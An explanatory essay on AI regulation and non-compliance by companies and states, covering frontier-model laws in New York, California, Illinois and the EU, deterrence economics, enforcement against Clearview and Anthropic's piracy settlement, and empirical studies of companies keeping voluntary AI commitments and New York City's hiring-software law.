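# Non-compliance with AI rules by states and companies, and research that regulation cannot reach

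## The argument and the rules it is about

Governments and companies have adopted a growing number of rules meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some are laws, some are treaties or proposed treaties, and some are promises that companies publish about their own conduct. Here, "AI rule" means any of these. A long-standing objection is that such rules cannot make AI development safe, because companies and governments will ignore the rules when it suits them, regulators will catch only some offenders, and some research will continue where no rule applies or can be enforced.

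The objection has four premises.

1. Companies and states break rules when breaking them pays.
2. Enforcement misses some of those who do.
3. Some research lies outside any rule, because lawmakers did not cover it or because nobody can tell that it is going on.
4. Even when everyone keeps the rules, some risk remains, since a rule can demand the wrong precautions or too few of them.

People often confuse two conclusions they draw from this argument. The first is that regulation is incomplete, because it cannot remove all the risk from AI development. The second is that regulation is futile and not worth having. Any one of the four premises is enough to show that regulation is incomplete, but all four together do not show that it is futile. The same premises hold for speed limits. Drivers in a hurry break them, police miss most speeders, the limits don't apply on private estates, and people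 die in crashes at lawful speeds. It doesn't follow that roads would be just as safe without speed limits.

Suppose that a fraction *r* of the dangerous work falls within a rule's reach, that a fraction *c* of that work complies, and that compliance removes a fraction *e* of the risk. The rule then removes *r* × *c* × *e* of the total risk. Undetected cheating lowers *c*, research out of reach lowers *r*, and badly chosen precautions lower *e*. With invented values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the rule removes 28% of the risk and leaves 72%, a reduction that still matters if the harm in question is a catastrophe. To show that the rule is futile, a critic has to show that the product is close to zero, or that the rule creates new risk which cancels the gain, for instance by driving the work to less careful developers (displacement). The calculation treats all the work as equally dangerous, but the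 developers who ignore a rule may well be the reckless ones, in which case the rule removes less of the risk than the formula suggests.

### Violations, avoidance and promises

"Non-compliance" can mean several things. One is a violation, conduct that breaks a rule applying to the actor. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) describe a likely case in *Mapping AI Policy*. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, built its database by scraping billions of images from platforms such as Facebook. Plaintiffs sued in 2021, alleging that this broke Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act and the privacy laws of several other states, and the case ended in a $50 million settlement in 2025. By 2023, American police had already run nearly a million searches with the product. A settlement leaves the allegation unproven, which makes violations harder to count.

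Avoidance means lawfully staying outside a rule, by not signing it, moving away, using an exemption, or rewriting one's own promise. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a law on developers of the most capable models, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a university computing project, by name. A New York university that trained an enormous model for research would have no obligations under the Act.

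The same Act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but allows the developer to change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. A company that regrets a commitment can therefore drop it openly, provided that the new text still covers the subjects on the Act's list. Escaping the Act by relocating is harder, because the Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Moving the head office achieves little unless the company also gives up its New York customers.

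Voluntary commitments are public promises that no court or agency can enforce as such. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing (2026), but it has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break its promise without breaking the law.

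Each of these calls for a different remedy. Bigger fines may deter violations, but closing a lawful exemption requires changing the law's scope. A company can be fined for breaking a promise only if a statute makes the promise binding, as New York's RAISE Act does. In the Act's findings, the legislature notes that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. The Act therefore imposes a civil penalty on large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks.

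### Rules on use and rules on development

Curl and Rozenshtein sort AI policy by the actor it targets, from chip designers through model developers and the businesses that deploy applications to end users. The important distinction for this argument is between developing a model and using one. Over half of the American states require disclaimers on deceptive AI-generated campaign media or ban its distribution, nearly all prohibit deepfake intimate imagery made without consent, and Massachusetts restricts police use of facial recognition. These rules govern use, whereas a rule on development governs what a company does while it trains and tests a model, possibly long before any customer sees it. Some laws fall between the two. Colorado's AI Act, for example, puts duties on developers to prevent discrimination by the systems that others later deploy.

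The objection is much stronger against rules on development than against rules on use. An illegal deepfake has to circulate to do its damage and usually leaves a victim with a reason to complain, whereas a training run may leave no trace that an outsider would recognise. New York does require large developers to report to the state every three months, or on another agreed schedule, but the reports summarise the developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Rules on use also have problems unrelated to detection. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts have blocked the election-deepfake laws of Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds.

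### Where the argument came from

The claim that AI research is too easy to hide is older than any of these laws. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, replied to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted the world to give up the technologies that could lead to machines with general human-level intelligence. McGinnis thought that international institutions already could not verify a ban on nuclear weapons, and that verifying a ban on AI would be far harder. Nuclear weapons depend on relatively few technologies and require heavy infrastructure and resources that few groups other than states possess. Many routes might lead to advanced AI, and researchers would probably find more. The research "can be done in a garage", and institutions no richer than colleges were already doing it. It also had wider commercial rewards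 than nuclear research, so even a country that banned only its own residents from doing it would struggle to enforce the ban.

Joy had suggested that scientists swear a kind of Hippocratic oath against dangerous AI research. McGinnis expected many to refuse because they did not share Joy's forecasts. He also expected governments concerned with defence to stop their scientists from honouring the oath, and private industry to pay others to ignore it. Finally, he argued that even a scientist who sincerely wanted to keep the oath would have trouble doing so because nobody can predict which discoveries will drive AI forward in the long run, a problem that better inspection would not solve.

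McGinnis's argument has aged badly as an account of the most capable models, which are far too large to train in a garage. The American state laws of 2025 and 2026 apply to models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and they keep their heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The argument has held up better for research into new methods, which can start with a small experiment or a proof on paper. McGinnis also qualified his claim, saying that a domestic ban would be hard to enforce "at least at current levels of technology".

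McGinnis concluded that the government should fund research into "friendly" AI, meaning AI that will not turn on people, and not regulate AI. He argued this partly because research can be done in secret, but also because he thought the fears about AI were exaggerated and that American restraint would encourage rogue nations to press ahead. A reader who doubts the last two claims can accept what he wrote about garages and still want rules on AI. McGinnis returned to the subject in a later chapter on restricting lines of research, and Koonin restated the general argument in 2026.

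Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, collected existing objections to regulating artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of fields. They wrote that regulation would have to be global, since a single nation that stayed out could be enough for a catastrophe, and limits in one country might spur others to go faster. No clear line separates AGI from narrower systems, so it would be hard to write a law that defines what is forbidden. Interest groups would lobby over the wording. Developers who privately regard the rules as a hindrance might follow their letter but not their intent, which could make the rules ineffective even if no one broke them.

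The sharpest objection comes from the economist James Miller. As Sotala and Yampolskiy report it, every nation would gain from avoiding an AGI race, but secret programmes would be so easy to run that most nations might violate a treaty against such a race. The reasoning is roughly that each government would prefer that everybody abstain, but cannot tell whether its rivals are cheating. Whoever gets to AGI first may gain an immense military and economic advantage, and being the only honest party could be ruinous, so each government cheats as a precaution.

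The argument assumes that research can be kept secret, which Sotala and Yampolskiy questioned. Cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, and they thought even fairly modest surveillance might plausibly detect these. If it can, a government no longer has to assume the worst about a rival, and the argument fails at an early step. They also relayed a suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman that machines could one day act as treaty inspectors, with access to everything and permission to report only violations. Neither reply is evidence that inspection works. Sotala and Yampolskiy were still "generally supportive of regulation". They pointed out that many technologies have come under international regulation despite the difficulties, and they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios. They admitted that they did not know which form of regulation would work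 best.

Other writers disagreed about much the same difficulties. LessWrong's short overview, *Regulation and AI Risk*, summarises two contributions from 2015. Kaushal and Nolan argued that rules on AGI development would give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt them, and they proposed government funding for projects that meet set criteria. The speed advantage is the displacement worry, and the futility conclusion needs an extra premise of this kind. Scherer replied to the pessimists that governments and large corporations were doing a growing share of AI research, which made the field easier to regulate than people who pictured a lone researcher might think. Scherer's guess looks right for the most capable models, at least, because lawmakers have since aimed their rules at those corporations.

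### The main rules at the end of 2026

The state laws in the table below share some terms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties begin. In New York, a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

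Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Californian, New York and European rules as generally requiring developers to assess and disclose how they identify, evaluate and manage risks. The state laws focus on catastrophic risk. Both the New York State Senate's text and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) define this as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

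| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters | Assess, manage and disclose risks; answer the European Commission's requests for information | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; full duties for large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
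| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with models in New York; full duties for large ones | Framework, transparency reports and incident reports (within 72 hours); large developers also file a disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; full duties for large ones | Similar to New York, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
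| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market, as well as impose fines, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

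California's maximum penalty, set out in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), is low partly because lawmakers reduced it. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists a cut from an earlier maximum of $10 million among the amendments to the bill. The Illinois figures come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, which adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. New York likewise gives private citizens no right to sue under its Act. The penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must still publish transparency reports and report incidents in New York, but the clause sets no fine for ignoring those duties.

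Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws form a patchwork or a national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork, to which Illinois added its law over strong opposition from the Trump administration. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. The table mostly supports the second reading. Illinois's audit is the one big difference in substance, and a company that builds its procedures for the strictest state will have done most of the work needed to comply with the other two states' laws.

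Published accounts also conflict on when the RAISE Act takes effect. The New York State Bar Association's *BLS EOY Wrap Up 2025* (2026) gives March 2026. That fits the original text, which set the date at ninety days after the governor's signature on December 19, 2025. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027. The correct date is January 1, 2027, which the amended Act substitutes for the ninety-day clause. The codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), verified on November 10, 2026, also gives that date. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. As of December 2026, neither New York's law nor Illinois's has taken effect, and the Commission has held its enforcement powers for about four months, so any record of how developers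 behave under binding frontier rules is still very short.

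## When breaking a rule pays a company

Economists have a standard way to state the claim that companies break rules when it pays. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected utility is higher than that of any other use of the same time and resources. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery, and it needs little change to apply to a company.

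Take a company that counts only money and is indifferent to risk. It complies with a rule when

*b* < *pF* + *r*

where *b* is its gain from the violation, *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *r* is whatever else it expects to lose. (This *r* is a sum of money and has nothing to do with the fraction *r* in the previous section.)

For a frontier developer, *b* is mostly time saved. Skipping a required test gets a model to customers sooner and saves the cost of the test. Competition raises *b* because customers who can't get a new model from one company may get one elsewhere.

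Becker defined *p* as the share of all offences that end in a conviction. That share depends on whether somebody notices the violation, an authority brings a case, the authority wins, and the company pays. If each of these four steps succeeds 70% of the time, *p* is only 24%. The statute caps *F*, and the company gives it less weight if payment is long delayed.

The last term, *r*, covers losses from customers leaving, staff resigning and markets closing. These losses mostly depend on the violation becoming known, which a journalist can bring about without a regulator's help. The value of *r* is therefore already an average over cases where the violation becomes known and cases where it doesn't.

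Raising the chance of conviction, *p*, is expensive because it takes inspectors and courts. Raising a fine costs society almost nothing, because the money just changes hands. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. He had doubts about that assumption, because estimates for seven serious crimes suggested that offenders usually respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his model means they like taking risks. He also thought the right number of offences is generally above zero, because past some point catching one more offender costs more than it saves, so a law may be working about as well as it should even if some people break it.

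### What two weeks are worth

OpenAI is a convenient example because its sales visibly depend on new releases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), citing an unnamed source, attributes the increase in revenue to demand for the company's latest software. By the end of November, annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

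Suppose a rule requires two more weeks of testing before a release, and 5% of sales in those weeks depends on the new model being available. Both numbers are invented. Two weeks of sales come to about $1.9 billion, so *b* is about $96 million. I assume for now that *r* is zero.

A fine of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, cannot deter this, because the company would still gain $95 million even if the fine were certain. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion on the same revenue, and a company facing that fine should comply once *p* exceeds about 6.4%. If the European Commission usually imposed a third of the maximum, *p* would have to exceed 19%.

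The 6.4% threshold is the same for a company of any size, since the gain and the fine both rise with revenue, but it differs for a company that is growing quickly because the EU's AI Act bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026), and about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to The Straits Times. On the assumptions used for OpenAI, Anthropic would gain about $129 million from releasing two weeks early. The largest fine that the Commission could base on 2025 turnover is $138 million, so *p* would have to exceed 94%. If the Commission took until 2027 to decide, and the preceding year means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, the maximum fine would be at least $1 billion and the threshold would drop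 to 13% or less.

The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the delay is four weeks and 10% of sales depends on the release, OpenAI's gain rises to $384 million and the necessary *p* to 26%. With eight weeks and 20%, the gain is $1.53 billion, which is more than the maximum fine, so no probability is high enough. However, *b* should be profit, and the example uses revenue. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 against revenue of $16.3 billion, so the profit on an extra dollar of sales may be much less than a dollar. Some customers would also have waited the two weeks and bought anyway.

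Putting *r* back into the calculation can change the answer more than any of this, because the Commission can also restrict access to the European market. If Europe accounted for a fifth of OpenAI's sales (another invented figure), losing three months of those sales would cost it $2.5 billion, well above the maximum fine. That loss, like the fine, has to be multiplied by its probability.

### Where the formula breaks down

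The example valued an early release by the sales it brings forward, but a company that thinks it is in a race will value it by what the winner gets. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If breaking a rule increased the company's chance of keeping that value by one percentage point, the violation would be worth $12.5 billion, more than eight times the maximum EU fine. An executive who believes that the first company to build AGI will dominate the world economy can justify any value of *b*, however large.

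No fine set as a percentage of turnover can keep up with that. An order that keeps the model off the market is more likely to work because it removes the gain. Enforcement against competitors also helps. Companies are tempted to skip a test partly because they fear a competitor has already skipped it, so a credible threat of enforcement against all of them lowers *b* for each.

A different problem arises when a company causes more harm than it can pay for, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Liability is supposed to make companies careful by making them pay for the damage they do, but a company can't lose more than it has. It therefore has no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would barely bankrupt it and one ten times worse.

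Suppose claimants could recover at most $200 billion from a developer, and one of its models has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $200 million. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society, but the developer would have a financial reason to refuse it because it would cost more than the developer expected to save.

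These figures are invented, but $200 billion is a realistic size for a leading developer. Financial Express reports that Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Its stock-market listing in November raised about $93.5 billion more, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026). Claimants could in principle also pursue the rest of the company's value, though much of that would probably vanish in the disaster that produced the claims. They would also compete with cloud providers for the money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report about the draft prospectus, describes roughly $450 billion in cloud contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel. In the same draft, Anthropic warns investors of immense liabilities for damage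 done by its models, up to catastrophic disruption.

The judgment-proof problem gives critics of regulation little support. It is a reason to doubt that the threat of lawsuits after a catastrophe will make developers careful beforehand, and so to want rules that apply earlier. A regulator can collect a fine for a missing safety test while the company is still solvent and nobody has been hurt.

Some fines go unpaid for the simpler reason that they far exceed the company's turnover. European privacy authorities easily discovered that Clearview AI, the facial-recognition company, had scraped photographs of Europeans. France, Greece and Italy each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 for insufficient cooperation, as GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI* records. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024 and attached four orders to end continuing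 violations, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that coordinates EU privacy regulators. CPO Magazine cites estimates that put Clearview's turnover at $1 million to $5 million a year. The fines total €95.7 million, about twenty times the highest estimate.

Regulators have struggled to collect their fines from Clearview. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) covers the problem, starting with the Greek fine. In April 2025, Italy's regulator was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission just to notify Clearview officially of a fine from three years earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). Clearview had not paid the Dutch fine by mid-2025, and a further penalty of €5.1 million was accruing, according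 to an August 2025 update to Werner's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (2024).

Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable" and denied that EU privacy law applied to the company. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that the regulator next considered pursuing the managers personally. That might work better, since a manager may want to visit Europe even if the company has no assets there to seize.

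Clearview was almost certain to be detected, and the fines were enormous for a firm of its size. Yet *pF* was close to zero, because Clearview didn't pay. In the United States, where plaintiffs could take the company to court, similar allegations led to the $50 million settlement described earlier. The leading AI developers would find it much harder to ignore a European fine, because they have European customers to lose. But a small developer that posted its model online for free, from a country with no interest in helping foreign regulators, could ignore a fine as easily as Clearview has.

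### The price of pirated books

Anthropic has paid heavily for past conduct, but under copyright law rather than a rule written for AI. The *Order on Fair Use* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California records that the company downloaded at least five million books from the pirate library Library Genesis in June 2021, and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022. It knew that both collections were pirated. Three authors sued in August 2024, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

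The resulting $1.5 billion settlement concerned pirated copies of books, though people sometimes describe it as the price of training AI on authors' work. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training language models on the books was fair use, meaning lawful copying without the owner's permission, but he rejected that defence for the pirated copies that Anthropic kept in a permanent "central library". Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that he did not decide whether pirating a book solely for training is fair use. He left damages, and whether the infringement was wilful, for a trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), but the parties settled in August 2025 before it took place.

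The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts Anthropic's payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. Statutory damages ranged from $200 to $150,000 a work, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. The order says that success at trial "was not assured". Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and the authors can still sue over its future conduct.

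The piracy did not pay if Anthropic gained only the price of the books. Seven million copies at $50 each, a generous estimate, would have cost $350 million, less than a quarter of the $1.5 billion settlement. Buying and scanning them would also have taken time, which may have been worth more to a young company than the money. But Anthropic told the court that neither collection was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. If that is true, the company gained very little from the piracy.

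Anthropic was much smaller when it made the decision. Its revenue was only $41 million as late as 2023, so a $1.5 billion judgment would probably have bankrupted it. That made it judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, and a possible $72 billion penalty should have deterred it no more than a much smaller one that would also have bankrupted it. By the time it had to pay, the company had grown enough to afford the settlement. It paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* (2026). The entire settlement equals about eight days of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate.

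The first payments reached authors in late November 2026, more than five years after the first of those two downloads. These authors received about 70% of what they are due and will get the rest after Anthropic makes its final payment into the fund. A start-up that expects either to fail or to become vastly richer within five years has little reason to fear a bill that comes this late. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about 100 authors and publishers left the settlement and filed their own suits, so the final cost could still rise.

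Private plaintiffs brought the case, and the prospect of damages for each of hundreds of thousands of works gave them a strong reason to sue. The state laws on frontier AI mostly lack anything comparable, and a company's failure to follow its own safety framework rarely harms half a million identifiable people.

### Obeying more than the fines explain

A $1 million fine gives large AI developers little reason to comply with California's SB 53, so the fine alone doesn't explain why OpenAI in May 2026 published the safety framework that the law requires. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a watchdog's claim that the company then failed to follow the framework, while OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. Even on the watchdog's account, OpenAI did part of what the law requires.

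The best-known general argument along these lines is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argued that companies have mixed motives. Some managers weigh the likely gains and penalties, but many obey because it is the law or they care what other people think, and the same manager may do both on different days. A regulator who treats every company as a cheat will antagonise those that would have cooperated, but some companies will exploit a regulator who trusts them all.

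Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended starting with persuasion. If the company refuses to improve, the regulator issues warnings, then imposes fines, and finally revokes the company's licence. If the company reforms, the regulator goes back to persuasion. They pictured this as a pyramid, with most of the work at the bottom. The severe sanctions at the top are still essential, because managers listen more carefully to advice from a regulator that could close their company down.

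Some of the evidence comes from Australian nursing homes. Braithwaite and the sociologist Toni Makkai interviewed the managers of about 400 homes and found that the penalties managers expected did little to explain which homes complied. In later work, compliance improved after visits from inspectors who made their disapproval clear but treated managers with respect. These findings concern ordinary regulation, where inspectors can see on a visit how residents are living. A nursing home also saves only a modest sum by cutting corners, while an AI company may have a trillion-dollar valuation at stake.

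Becker's framework can accommodate much of this. He allowed for "law-abidingness" as a separate influence on behaviour, and *r* can include a company's concern for its reputation. But an economist can then explain whatever a company does by supposing an *r* that makes it rational. The formula is only informative when somebody can estimate *r* without looking at whether the company complied.

The AI laws differ in how well they suit the pyramid. The European Commission's powers run from requests for information up to restrictions on market access, close to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. California's maximum penalty is low, so a regulator there has much less room to escalate.

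Escalation also assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other again. A regulator can forgive a late report and be stricter about the next one, and most duties in the current laws allow this. Escalation is much less suitable when a single violation could cause a catastrophe, because the harm would occur before the regulator could escalate.

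## How far companies have kept AI rules and promises

The laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured compliance with them systematically. Researchers have instead studied two sets of voluntary commitments and a New York City law on hiring software. They rely mostly on what companies publish, so they can count the companies that visibly complied but often can't tell whether the others broke a rule, complied in private or had nothing to comply with.

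### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report what their models can and cannot do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers disregarded leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreeing on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

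The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but only the 17% figure fits the individual companies' scores.

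The 53% measures what companies disclosed publicly, not the share of promises they kept. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security but no public description of it would score zero on security, and it might have good reason not to publish one, since the details could help a thief.

Other features of the method raise the scores. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%. Meta's partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

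The scope of the promises is also unclear. The version that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whichever version it had signed, but a company that never built a more powerful model could argue that several of the commitments did not apply to it.

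Even a perfect score would not prove that the promises had changed what companies did, because the study does not measure what they would have done otherwise. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, some of what looks like compliance is what companies were already doing before they made the promises.

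A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* had asked the companies directly in 2024, and six of the first seven signatories replied. In Wang and colleagues' summary, the journalist found evidence of work on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting. The replies could have covered unpublished work, so it is mildly reassuring that the two exercises broadly agree, though companies are not neutral when describing their own conduct.

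### The Seoul commitments

The promises companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are easier to check, because they involve publishing a document by a deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the Paris summit of February 10–11, 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). The number of signatories later rose to 20.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. This is much better evidence of broken promises than a low score in the White House study, since an unpublished framework does not satisfy a promise to publish one. It does not show that the eight companies manage risk badly. A group of Chinese developers had signed similar domestic commitments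 in 2024, and a company may have internal procedures that it never published.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) assessed the frameworks of the 12 companies that did publish them. They used 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. They also found the commitments so vague that a reader would struggle to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

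These scores rate only the written frameworks, so a company that ignored a strong framework would score higher than one that fully followed a weak one. The weights on the criteria are also a matter of judgement.

The vagueness matters because the strongest Seoul promise depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself. Signatories said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. If a company never clearly states a threshold, nobody can show that it has crossed it. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so vague wording can also limit what the state can enforce. Companies' lawyers have a reason to prefer such wording, because a company that makes a specific promise can be caught breaking it.

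### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. They must have the software independently audited for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates they use it. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Lawmakers wanted applicants to be able to avoid employers with biased software, which would push employers to choose better software.

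For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits and notices in October and November 2023. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Acting as job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
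|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The law covers only software that plays a large enough part in the decision, so we cannot conclude that 95% of employers broke it. It applies only when an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use the same software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other criterion would have to comply. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

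The study lists seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice, some of them innocent. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided, perhaps correctly, that the law doesn't cover how it uses the software. It may email its notice after somebody applies, which the students would have missed because they never submitted applications. The documents may also be on a part of the website where nobody would think to look. Other explanations amount to a violation, such as an employer never having heard of the law, or running the audit and deciding not to post it. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a problem the researchers named "null compliance".

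*Consumer Reports* then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Only 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits the students had not found. Another said it used such software elsewhere but, because of the law, not for jobs in New York City. That employer avoided the law's requirements, but it also spared New York applicants the software that worried the lawmakers.

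There is some evidence of deliberate violations. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to post the results. An audit that finds bias can help people sue the employer for discrimination. American regulators have traditionally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits fell below that threshold, yet auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fail it. One possible explanation is that employers post mainly favorable results.

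The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students searched only a few months after the law took effect, so compliance may have improved later. But a state audit gives little reason to expect much improvement. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's consumer and worker protection agency enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Most complaints are supposed to reach the agency through the city's 311 hotline, but the hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

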